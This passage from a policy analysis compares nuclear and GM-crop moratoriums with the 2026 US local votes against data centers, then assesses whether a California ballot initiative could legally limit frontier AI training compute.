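In Oregon, the initiative threatened two reactors that Portland General Electric planned at Pebble Springs. The company canceled them in 1982. Neighboring Washington had no such law, but its public power consortium still abandoned four of the five reactors it was building, after overestimating demand and running far over budget. In 1983 the consortium defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. Pebble Springs would very likely have failed even without the initiative, and Oregon's customers may have been lucky that it failed early.

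Montana never had a serious reactor project for its moratorium to stop. After 1978, American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades. No company had begun building one in Montana by 2025, four years after the repeal.

The same test suggests that Sweden's freeze on new reactors was not the main obstacle for much of the time it was in force. Power companies have been allowed to build replacement reactors since 2011, but none has opened. The state-owned utility Vattenfall began planning one and then stopped when electricity prices were low. In 2025 parliament agreed to offer state loans and price guarantees, which suggests lifting the ban had not been enough. The freeze probably mattered more in the 1980s, when Sweden had companies and workers who had just built twelve reactors.

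Italy's 2011 vote stopped a plan that might well have failed without it. The state-controlled utility Enel planned to build at least four large French-designed reactors with the French company EDF and have the first running by about 2020. EDF's own reactor of this type at Flamanville, in Normandy, took seventeen years to build instead of the planned five and cost about four times the original estimate. The 1987 vote had a greater effect because it led politicians to close working plants and abandon reactors already under construction, although Chernobyl might have led them to do some of that anyway.

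### Activity that moved abroad

A country that stops generating nuclear power can still import it. Italy imports around a sixth of its electricity, much of it through lines from France, which generates most of its power in nuclear plants. Italians therefore avoided having reactors on their own territory but kept using nuclear power. French nuclear power was cheap, so Italy would have bought some of it even if its own small plants had stayed open.

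Austria has also imported more electricity than it exported in most years since 2001. Some of this power came from countries with reactors near the Austrian border, including the Czech Republic. Austrian protesters tried for years to stop the Czech plant at Temelín, but Austrian voters had no say over it. Oregon gets some nuclear power from the Columbia plant in Washington, the only reactor that Washington's consortium finished. In Oregon, the conditions of the 1980 initiative also apply to the small reactor designed by NuScale, a company that grew out of research at Oregon State University. NuScale planned its first plant in Idaho but canceled the project in 2023 because of rising costs.

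Swiss farming is a partial exception. Importing approved modified feed has been legal throughout the moratorium, and Switzerland has approved one modified soybean and three kinds of maize, but the farm sector has chosen not to import any. The moratorium did not shift the growing of modified crops for Swiss farms to other countries, because Swiss farmers did not want those crops, whether grown at home or abroad. This depended on consumers who cared and on suppliers who could provide unmodified soybeans. A country can restrict an activity at home without increasing it abroad only if its customers also refuse to buy the product.

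### Costs and benefits

The Swiss government found that the crop moratorium had no discernible economic effect, which is the best official estimate available. It also found no sign that the moratorium had reduced research, although it had predicted in 2004 that scientists might leave. In 2009 it reported that research on genetic engineering had if anything increased, perhaps because the state had funded a program to study the banned crops.

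Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (2014). On average, farmers who adopted genetically modified crops used 37% less pesticide, harvested 22% more and earned 68% higher profits. But the gains were largest in developing countries, and the studies mainly covered soybeans, maize and cotton. Switzerland grows no cotton, and its farms are small and grow a lot of grass, so these figures are weak evidence of what Swiss farmers lost under the moratorium.

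Breeders hope to use gene editing to produce potatoes, grapes and apples that resist disease, which would let farmers spray less. If EU farmers adopt these varieties in the next few years, the Swiss moratorium will begin to keep out crops that Swiss farmers might want. Organic farmers and campaigners answer that conventional breeding already produces some disease-resistant varieties, and that customers would be unable to avoid modified food if nobody can detect it.

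Estimates for nuclear power are larger and less certain. *Environmental and Health Impacts of a Policy to Phase Out Nuclear Power in Sweden* (Staffan Qvist and Barry Brook, 2015) calculated that closing Barsebäck early had caused about 2,400 deaths and 95 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions by October 2014. The two reactors would have produced roughly 100 terawatt-hours in that time, so the figures imply that coal plants replaced almost all of the lost output. That is close to a worst case, since some of the replacement power came from cleaner sources. Denmark had also pressed for the closure, regardless of the Swedish vote.

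A similar rough calculation can be made for Zwentendorf, which would have produced nearly 5 terawatt-hours a year if it ran 80% of the time. In *The Lancet* in 2007, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that European coal power caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power fewer than 0.1. If coal had replaced all of Zwentendorf's output, the vote would have led to around 120 more deaths a year. Austria did build a coal plant nearby, at Dürnrohr, which used power lines meant for the reactor. But the plant had modern filters, and Austria also relied on hydropower and imports, so the real number was probably much lower.

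Average death rates leave out part of what Austrians were voting on. A serious accident at Zwentendorf could have forced people to leave land within 50 kilometers of Vienna, and even a very small chance of that is some reason not to run the plant. The vote also spared Austria from having to store spent fuel for thousands of years. But Austrians voted after they had paid for the plant, when stopping it wasted the most money. Had they voted in 1971, before construction began, they could have avoided the same risk for almost nothing.

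## The data center votes of 2026

On November 3, 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centers. The side that wanted to limit data centers won 40 of them. Bonatesta (2026) sorted the measures by type for Ballotpedia in *Voters favored limiting data center development*.

| What the measure proposed | Number | Result | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
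| Partial ban, for example on large data centers only | 12 | Approved | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved | Maine |
| Zoning rules for rural areas | 2 | Approved | Adams County, Ohio |
| A public vote on each very large development | 2 | Approved | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin |
| Advisory statement against data centers | 2 | Approved | Illinois |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Approved | Perry, Ohio |
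| Advisory statement in favor of data centers | 7 | Defeated | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Rezoning land for a data center | 4 | Defeated | Wilmington, Ohio |
| Allowing data centers on one piece of land | 1 | Defeated | Boulder City, Nevada |
| Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Defeated | Ashville, Ohio |
| Extra review of large developments | 1 | Defeated | Harwood, North Dakota |

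Harwood was the exception, because voters there rejected a restriction. Across all the measures, 77% of voters opposed data center development, according to Mahoney (2026) in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

Of the 41 measures, fewer than half were bans or moratoriums, and nine were advisory. Mahoney's statement that voters outside Harwood either banned construction or halted every planned facility is therefore too strong. In Ashville, voters rejected a summary of terms for the village's talks with the developer EdgeConneX, although news reports described the vote as blocking a campus already under construction.

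Voters had also sided against data centers in all six local votes held earlier in the year. The run ended on December 1, when Clarksville, Arkansas, approved two measures to help finance a data center. So far, 46 of 49 results have gone against data centers. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) lists two more votes due this month. Hollis, Maine, will vote on December 8 on a 180-day moratorium, and Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on December 15 on banning data centers that use 25 megawatts or more.

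### How the measures reached the ballot

In September, *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) counted 38 measures for the year. Citizen petitions had qualified 31 of them, and the other seven had come from local governments. Twenty-nine were binding and nine were advisory.

Local petitions need few signatures. Residents of Clarksville handed in 425 for each of their two referendums. In Wilmington, Ohio, campaigners needed 1,122 valid signatures and filed 1,529. Volunteers can collect that many in a few hundred hours of combined work.

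Even so, some petitions failed, usually for legal reasons. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* lists several:

- In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land.
- In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not force a vote on tax incentives for a data center.
- In Joplin, Missouri, campaigners collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed.
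- In Mason, Michigan, the council repealed the data center rules that petitioners were challenging, which canceled the vote and left the council free to pass new ones.

The record of 46 out of 49 covers only places where a measure got through this process, and people are more likely to start a petition where they expect to win. It probably overstates how likely a typical American town is to vote no, though national polls suggest that most towns still would.

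Little is known about what the two sides spent, so it is unclear whether such lopsided majorities could be repeated on a larger scale if companies ran the kind of campaign they ran against genetically modified food labels in California.

### Monterey Park's ban

In June 2026, voters in Monterey Park, a dense suburb east of Los Angeles, approved a ban on data centers by 86% to 14%. Residents had organized in late 2025 against a proposed data center about the size of four football fields. The city council first imposed a temporary moratorium, then put the ban on the ballot, so campaigners did not have to collect signatures.

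The council could have banned data centers without asking voters, but a later council could then have lifted the ban. Lifting it now would normally take another public vote. The ban should also be fairly safe in court, because it rests on the city's power over land use.

Monterey Park has no room for the largest AI campuses, which can cover hundreds of acres. The ban probably blocked one medium-sized project.

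### Port Washington's vote on tax deals

Port Washington, a Wisconsin city of roughly 12,000 people on Lake Michigan, is the site of a $15 billion data center campus. The developer, Vantage, is building it for OpenAI and Oracle, and it will use close to a gigawatt of power. Residents angry about the project proposed an ordinance on how the city pays for large developments. Voters passed it in April 2026 by 2,710 to 1,371, or 66%.

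The ordinance concerns *tax incremental districts*, which Wisconsin cities use to attract development. A city pays for roads, pipes and other costs in the district, then recovers the money from the extra property tax from new buildings. Port Washington must now get voters' approval before it creates a district with a base value of at least $10 million or project costs above $10 million. The rule applies to any kind of development.

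A regional chamber of commerce sued to block the ordinance. In October a judge sided with the city and the citizen group behind the measure, according to Miston (2026) in *Port Washington data center, judge upholds voter approval ordinance*. Schulz (2026) also covered the ruling in *Judge Dismisses Suit Opposing Port Washington Residents New Power*. The vote stands "at least for now", according to Gaul (2026) in *Residents weigh in after Ozaukee judge dismisses challenge to Port Washington TID*.

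The campus is going ahead. In September a judge dismissed a separate lawsuit against its tax incentives (Schulz, 2026, *Judge dismisses lawsuit challenging Port Washington data center TID*). The vote gave residents a veto over future large tax deals, but it came too late to apply to the project that had upset them. A developer that doesn't need such a deal could still build without a public vote.

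### Sunbury's 25-megawatt limit

On November 3, voters in Sunbury, a small city north of Columbus, Ohio, amended the city's charter to ban data centers that use 25 megawatts or more. That much continuous power would supply about 20,000 American homes. The limit allows the server rooms that a hospital or local company might need but rules out any data center built for training frontier AI.

Conserve Ohio, which failed to get a statewide ban at the same threshold onto the 2026 ballot, worked with campaigners in many Ohio towns on the wording of their measures, according to *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Times Republican, 2026). This helps explain why so many local measures look alike. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists Conneaut, Defiance and Oregon (a city near Toledo) as passing the same limit.

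Sunbury's campaigners were worried about a possible Amazon project. The day after the vote, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* that the project's fate was unclear. The council can't repeal the limit by itself, because changing a city charter in Ohio requires a popular vote, but state lawmakers could try to preempt it.

Trenton, in southwestern Ohio, passed its ban by 80% to 20%. Organizers hope it will keep out an 18-building Amazon campus. The ban probably won't affect a smaller Amazon campus already under construction nearby, so residents may get much of the noise and traffic anyway.

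### Harwood and Clarksville

Harwood is a town of about 940 people near Fargo, North Dakota. In September 2025, its council rezoned 320 acres of farmland for a multibillion-dollar data center built by Applied Digital. The mayor had signed a nondisclosure agreement with the company in July. Residents learned of the project about three weeks before construction began, according to Michael Swartz, a software developer who lives in the town and was interviewed for *'Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer'* (Rogelberg, 2026).

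Swartz and his neighbors proposed an amendment to the town's charter. It would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the town approved any large industrial development. Voters rejected it by 325 to 105.

That result is weak evidence of what Harwood residents think of data centers. Greenwood (2026) reports in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the amendment would not have affected the Applied Digital project. The amendment also covered other industries, and Mayor Blake Hankey argued that the reviews would cost too much for such a small town. A resident who disliked the data center could easily have agreed with him.

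Clarksville's two votes upheld ordinances that let the city issue up to $55 billion in industrial revenue bonds for a data center that Serverfarm is building (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). Under this kind of deal, the city formally owns the property and leases it to the company. The company's lease payments cover the bonds, and it makes agreed payments to the city instead of paying ordinary property tax.

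About a hundred residents came to a town hall in July, having sent in more than 80 questions, and some asked whether Clarksville was giving away too much, according to Arkansas Advocate's *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center* (2026). But a no vote would not have directly stopped the project. McCauley noted that the vote was on how to finance it, not whether to build it.

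In both towns, companies had already begun building, and the vote could not cancel their permission. That may have made some opponents feel they had nothing left to gain. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Port Washington's voters were in the same position and chose to restrict future projects.

### Why people oppose data centers

No poll appears to have asked people why they voted as they did on these measures. The best evidence comes from national surveys about building a data center nearby. They suggest that most opponents are concerned about electricity, water and their surroundings, and that worries about AI itself are secondary.

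In March 2026, Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found that 71% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. By comparison, 53% opposed a local nuclear plant, and that figure has never exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001.

In April, Gallup asked data center opponents to explain their opposition in their own words. Half mentioned resource use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, such as traffic or better uses for the land, and a similar share mentioned higher bills and other costs. Only 14% gave a negative view of AI as their main concern, according to RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*.

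AI appeared more important in a May survey. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) gave 1,000 adults a list of things they might consider if a company proposed a data center in their community. Energy or water prices came first, at 59%, followed by environmental harm, at 50%. But 44% also chose job losses from AI or automation, and 37% chose AI changing society for the worse.

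The two surveys' results differ mainly because of their question formats. Verasight's list reminded people of concerns they would not have raised themselves, so its figures probably overstate how much those concerns drive opposition. Gallup's 14% may be too low, since someone who mentions water first may never mention AI. Verasight also asked everyone, including people who would support a data center.

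*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61% between early spring and early summer. The share of Americans who expected AI to harm the country barely changed over the same months, at about 40%, so growing fear of AI does not explain the increase in opposition.

The Annenberg researchers also found that 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. But the two groups opposed local data centers almost equally, at 64% and 60%. If fear of AI were the main reason for opposing data centers, heavy users should have opposed them much less.

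These results don't rule out dislike of AI as a background influence. Many of the 49% who already opposed data centers in the spring may have disliked AI all along. *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), a survey of more than 3,200 adults by the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, listed five factors, including AI development. Close to 80% of opponents said that all five had influenced them. When opponents explained their views in their own words, they most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment".

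The same researchers asked people who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, although 22% wanted more than $1 million. About 17% of respondents already supported a data center, so if a $10,000 rebate won over half of the rest, support would reach almost 60%. In Harwood, paying each resident $10,000 would cost about $9.4 million, less than 1% of the cost of a multibillion-dollar campus. However, respondents may not mean what they say about hypothetical money, and someone who thinks AI might cause a catastrophe has little reason to accept a rebate for hosting a data center.

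Campaigners for an AI pause can't count everyone who voted against a data center as a supporter. A person can vote for a 25-megawatt limit, use a chatbot every day and be happy for the data center to be built in another state. The industry could also address many of the complaints without slowing AI development, by paying for its own power plants, using less water or building farther from homes.

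Separate evidence suggests that Americans want stricter rules for AI. In the Annenberg survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate it. In a November NBC exit poll reported by Times Republican, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined the two subjects, so we can't tell how many people were voting about AI.

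The data center votes also differ from the usual pattern, where support for a restriction falls during the campaign. Unsure people who voted no would have helped defeat the 13 measures that favored data centers but hurt the 27 restrictions, which passed anyway. Most people probably had a firm opinion by November, because a data center is easy to picture and its effects are local. Many voters in Wrightstown, Wisconsin, said an advisory question on data centers was the main reason they voted in the August primary, according to NBC26's *Village of Wrightstown voters say no to data center development*.

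Opinion had also changed quickly and could change back. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers?* reported that in early 2026 many Americans would accept a local data center even if it raised their electricity bills a little, and that many admitted knowing little about the subject.

### Jobs, taxes and electricity bills

The industry's main argument is that data centers bring jobs and tax revenue. Nick Phillips, an executive at Applied Digital, told Rogelberg that the company chose Harwood partly because it could bring the community jobs and other economic benefits. President Trump has accused communities that block data centers of choosing poverty over "tremendous amounts of money", according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026).

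The tax argument is stronger. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, gets more than a third of its general revenue from them. Few other businesses bring in as much taxable equipment while adding so few children to the schools.

Data centers provide jobs mostly during construction. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state's legislative auditors, found that a typical 250,000-square-foot building employs about 1,500 people at the height of construction but only about 50 once it opens. Yet Gallup found that 55% of people who supported a local data center mentioned jobs, while only 13% mentioned tax revenue.

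Opponents reply that towns often give the tax revenue away to attract the developer. This is a fair point about some deals, and several of the 2026 measures dealt with it. In Perry, for example, more than 87% of voters voted to require developers that want tax breaks to give the village financial guarantees. Measures like this, which don't ban data centers, could make them a better deal for residents without reducing the number that companies build.

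Electricity bills are harder to control through a local vote. Ohio belongs to a power market that covers all or part of 13 states, and a large data center can push up prices across much of that area. If Sunbury keeps Amazon out and the company builds two counties away, Sunbury's residents avoid the noise and keep their farmland but may still pay more for power. Preventing that would require action by the state or by the utilities' regulators.

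Companies have tried to calm this fear. In March, the White House announced a pledge signed by companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to build their own energy supply so that households would not pay for it, RealClearPolling reported. The pledge evidently had not persuaded many voters by November. Jamil Davis, an organizer with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centers almost every time he knocked on a door.

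Davis also argued that companies choose poor and mostly Black communities for data centers. Part of those residents' complaint is that other people get the benefits. More tax revenue for the city or county would not necessarily reach the neighborhood where people have to breathe the exhaust from gas turbines.

### How much computing power the votes stopped

There is no reliable count of the megawatts that the 2026 votes blocked, because many of the towns had no specific project of known size and companies have had only a month to respond to the November results. Figures for local opposition in general allow a rough estimate.

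The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* estimates that public opposition has stalled or blocked projects worth more than $100 billion. The Port Washington campus costs $15 billion for nearly a gigawatt, and Applied Digital has announced that its Harwood site will cost $3 billion for about 280 megawatts. At those prices, $100 billion would buy around 7 to 9 gigawatts. But announced costs like these usually leave out the chips, which can bring the total to as much as $50 billion per gigawatt. If the $100 billion includes chips, the affected capacity could be as low as 2 gigawatts.

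Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that American data centers would need between 74 and 132 gigawatts by 2028. Two to nine gigawatts would be roughly 2% to 12% of that. The share due to ballot measures must be much smaller, because the $100 billion also includes projects that councils rejected, lawsuits delayed, or developers dropped after protests.

In Wilmington, about 80% of voters refused to rezone four pieces of land for a $6 billion data center. At the same prices, it might have used about half a gigawatt of power, or less if the cost includes chips. The vote denied a particular company the land it had chosen, unlike a general ban in a town where no developer wanted to build.

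A data center project can continue after its developer loses a site. In August 2025 the Tucson city council refused to annex land for a large data center called Project Blue. Amazon, the expected user, later withdrew, which researchers at Caltech attribute to local concerns about water. But the developer, Beale Infrastructure, continued the project in the surrounding county with a design that needs much less water for cooling. It also pursued a 600-acre campus in nearby Marana, where the town clerk rejected the opponents' petition.

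This is only one case, and it involved a council decision, not a popular vote, but it shows that a company can respond by changing the design or moving a few miles. AI companies can train a model almost anywhere with enough electricity and a good network connection. They also need only a limited number of very large sites, so a few willing towns could make up for dozens that refuse.

Moving a rejected project takes time, however. Developers choose sites largely for their access to the power grid, and a company that starts again elsewhere may wait years for a new connection. Local votes could therefore slow the growth of compute somewhat, even if every rejected project were eventually built elsewhere. The effect will grow if towns that have spare power nearby and are willing to host data centers become scarce.

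Officials have imposed many more local halts than voters have. Ohio had about 125 local moratoriums by September, most of them in townships, compared with the 11 bans that Ohioans approved on November 3. The votes may still influence those officials, who can see how candidates associated with data centers fared. Sherrod Brown, for example, won a US Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers".

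A statewide pause is harder to avoid because a company can't just move to the next town. New York paused permits for large data centers by executive order in July 2026. Texas, one of the country's biggest data center markets, has also paused permits, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Maine's legislature passed a bill for a statewide pause, but the governor vetoed it.

None of these state pauses came from a popular vote. Ohio could be the first state to hold one, and an October poll found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. Conserve Ohio's proposed amendment, however, would be permanent, and its petition has become harder to complete. *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (Kasler, 2026) reports that Ohio bases its signature requirement on the number of people who voted for governor, and that turnout in November was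 a record. The statewide petition therefore needs more signatures because of the same election in which many Ohio towns voted against data centers.

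## Whether a state vote could bind frontier AI developers

A state has more power over AI companies than a town does. A town can keep out a data center, but it has almost no power over the company that wanted to use it. California already regulates the companies that train frontier AI, and its voters could try to impose much stricter rules than its legislature has.

### What state laws already reach

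California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and in force from January 2027, has similar rules and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require yearly outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026).

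These duties don't depend on where a company keeps its computers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as everywhere else. States are also hiring people to enforce the laws. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit in November.

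So a state can at least make these firms disclose information. The three laws don't show whether it can also make them stop training, because none of them requires that. California came closest with SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Klaus and colleagues recall that the bill split the industry. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, which he could not have done if it had been a citizen initiative.

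A city vote in San Francisco could not impose a pause on the companies there, because SB 53 overrides new city and county rules on catastrophic risk from frontier AI.

### A compute limit on the 2028 ballot

Suppose Californians vote in November 2028 on an initiative that forbids training any AI model with more than 10²⁷ operations until a state body certifies that the model is safe. The limit is ten times the threshold in SB 53, so that it doesn't cover models people already use. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40% of full speed, would reach it in about nine and a half months.

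The initiative would have to define training carefully and include later work in the count, because a company could otherwise stay just under the limit and then improve the model with further training. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now in Congress, counts the original run and any later substantial modification, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill would also let federal officials suspend work on a dangerous model, and a suspension would normally cover new models trained largely on that model's outputs. An initiative could copy both rules. Compute that a company uses after training, when it lets a finished model work longer on each problem, would be harder to address.

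A fixed compute limit also allows more capable models over time. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, 10²⁷ operations in November 2030 would achieve the same performance as eight times as many on the day of the vote. The initiative could let officials lower the limit, but opponents would then warn that nobody knows how low it might go. The FRONTIER Act avoids this complaint by letting officials raise its thresholds but not lower them.

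"Safe" also needs a definition. Under the bill, a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of contributing to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of incident. A company that expects its model to cure diseases could claim to pass even if the risk were large. A stricter test would require proof that a catastrophe is very unlikely, but perhaps nobody could supply that proof.

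The measure must also say what happens when the state body can't decide. If a model stays blocked until the body approves it, the pause could last for decades, as California's halt on new nuclear plants has. If the model counts as approved after 180 days without a decision, companies can get approval just by waiting.

A new commission could handle certification, as in Alexander Oldham's withdrawn measure, and the attorney general could sue violators. California's constitution forbids initiatives that give a power or duty to a named private corporation, so an initiative could not single out OpenAI by name or appoint a particular private laboratory as the tester. It would have to define the developers and testers by criteria.

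Fines would need to be large to bind frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act's top tier starts with companies that have spent $10 billion on AI development over three years, or about $9 million a day. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million equals less than three hours of that spending. Under the federal bill, defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and people who willfully defied one could go to prison.

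Developers could also start training runs early. The initiative would have to qualify by late June 2028 and would probably take effect in December, which would give them more than five months' warning. Exempting runs already under way would encourage this, but stopping them partway would give companies a more sympathetic case in court, since they could point to billions of dollars spent lawfully.

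### Three designs

The initiative could apply to training inside California, to the sale of models there, or to companies based there.

| What the rule forbids | Moving the computers | Moving the staff | Moving the headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in California without certification | Avoids the rule | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| Selling or offering an uncertified model in California | No help | No help | No help |
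| Training anywhere, by companies based in California | No help | No help unless top management goes too | Avoids the rule |

A rule covering only training done inside California would be the easiest to defend in court, but also the easiest to avoid. Most of the largest new AI data centers are in other states, such as Texas and Tennessee, and an engineer in San Francisco can start a training run there remotely. Voters could widen the rule to cover anyone who directs training from California. To avoid this, companies would have to relocate researchers, some of whom might resign instead. But it would be hard to say which of the thousands of people who contribute code and ideas to a model were directing its training.

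The sale rule is much harder to avoid, because it applies regardless of where a company trains its models or is registered. A developer could avoid it only by keeping the model out of California. The state has about 12% of the American population and around 14% of the economy, so withdrawing might put roughly 7% of revenue at risk for a company that earns half its revenue in the United States.

The company could reduce that loss by still selling its older models in California. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after an order from the privacy regulator, then returned once it had added notices and controls. This shows that a company will sometimes make modest changes to stay in a large market. It would have far less reason to give up a new generation of models worldwide to keep one state's customers, especially if competitors carried on.

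A sale rule also does not cover a model that a company trains and keeps for itself. Voters could extend the rule to internal use at offices in California. This would be a stronger measure than it sounds, because engineers at these companies use their employers' models for much of their work. A developer could not give its newest model to most of its staff without moving them out of the state.

The third design, a rule on companies based in California, would cover their training anywhere in the world. It would have to depend on where companies have their headquarters rather than where they are incorporated, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent and Meta have all been Delaware corporations. But companies can move their headquarters, as Tesla did in 2021 when it moved to Texas and kept a large engineering operation in California. The rule would also miss Microsoft and Amazon, which are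 based in Washington State, and every foreign developer.

### How far the pork case helps

The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states. Judges have long inferred from this that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. AI companies would almost certainly use this principle, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, to challenge a moratorium passed by state vote.

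California's best precedent is another initiative, Proposition 12, which about 63% of voters approved in 2018. It bans the sale in California of pork from breeding pigs confined so tightly that they can't lie down or turn around, or from those pigs' immediate offspring. California imports nearly all its pork, so farmers elsewhere bear most of the cost, according to Justia's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The US Supreme Court let the law stand in May 2023.

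The pork producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states, but all nine justices rejected that rule. The producers also argued that the law's burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighed its benefits to Californians. They lost that argument five to four, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), and the five justices in the majority did not agree on why.

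Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought judges had no way to weigh business costs against moral benefits. Justices Sotomayor and Kagan were willing to weigh them but thought the pork producers had not shown a substantial burden. According to a Federalist Society summary, Chief Justice Roberts and three others thought the producers had alleged a substantial burden and wanted a lower court to look again. Barrett also considered the burden substantial. Six justices were therefore willing to weigh costs against benefits, and five accepted that even a rule about pigpens could substantially burden interstate commerce, so an AI developer could plausibly win a similar challenge.

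The analogy is closest for the sale rule. A model, like a pork chop, shows no trace of how it was made, and California would again be setting a condition on what people may sell in the state. Its position would be stronger than in *Ross* for two reasons. The benefit would be the physical safety of its own residents, which judges take more seriously than concern for animals in Iowa. AI companies can also block customers by location fairly easily, whereas pork producers said they couldn't tell where a given cut of meat would end up, as Courthouse News reported.

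It would be worse in another respect, because farmers knew what they had to build to comply with Proposition 12, while an AI developer might spend years seeking a certificate that no official was willing to sign. That possibility makes the rule look more like a ban. But bans on sales can survive in court too. Federal appeals judges upheld California's ban on selling foie gras made by force-feeding birds.

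*Ross* gives much less support to a rule on what California companies do elsewhere. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, struck down the part of a California law that made state residents pay artists a royalty on art they resold outside the state. *Ross* weakened some of the reasoning behind such decisions, but Gorsuch distinguished Proposition 12 from laws that directly regulate out-of-state deals by people with no connection to the state. California could reply that a company headquartered in San Francisco has a strong connection, but the outcome is hard to predict.

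The pork rule's supporters eventually won in court, but lawsuits and late regulations kept California from fully enforcing the rule until January 2024, more than five years after the vote.

### Free speech

American judges have treated computer code as a form of speech since around 2000, but they have also recognized that code performs functions. A government may usually restrict those functions for reasons unrelated to the code's message if the restriction serves an important purpose and doesn't limit much more speech than necessary.

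California would argue that training a model is an industrial process and that its compute limit applies equally to a model that writes poetry and one that designs proteins. Developers could cite a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's special tax on the ink and paper newspapers used. A state can't avoid free-speech protections by regulating speakers' supplies instead of their speech. A compute limit would also fall on a few large developers, much as Minnesota's tax fell mostly on a few large newspapers.

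Judges have not settled whether a model's outputs are speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide to proceed. The judge said she was not yet prepared to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. Even if the outputs have no speaker, users have a right to receive information. The sale rule is the most vulnerable to that argument because it would keep Californians from using a model that people in Nevada could use.

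xAI raised free-speech claims when it sued Colorado in April 2026 over a law against discrimination by automated systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026). California would have an easier case defending a compute limit, because Colorado's law could influence what a model says about people and a compute limit would not. The state would still need evidence, not just campaign slogans, that models above the limit are more dangerous and that certification reduces the danger.

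### Foreign affairs

Only the federal government conducts foreign policy. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law penalizing companies that did business with Burma, because it interfered with sanctions Congress had designed. In 2003 the Court blocked a California law that made insurers disclose Holocaust-era policies, because the president had negotiated a different approach with Germany.

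AI developers would argue that a state pause undermines the national policy of staying ahead of China. The attorney general's memo in the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) describes American dominance in AI as official policy. But a stated ambition is a weaker basis for overriding state law than the sanctions law or the agreement with Germany, and many ordinary state laws make American companies less competitive. In 2008 the Supreme Court refused to let a presidential memorandum override Texas criminal procedure, even though the memorandum was meant to carry out a ruling of the International Court of Justice.

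An initiative's chances in court would depend heavily on how campaigners wrote and sold it. Montana banned TikTok in 2023, partly because of the app's ties to China. A federal judge blocked the ban before it took effect, on free-speech grounds and because the state was trying to make foreign policy. A California initiative that let training resume once China agreed to a similar pause would be open to the same foreign-policy objection, although that condition might reassure voters. An initiative justified only by risks to Californians would be safer in court.

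### Federal preemption in December 2026

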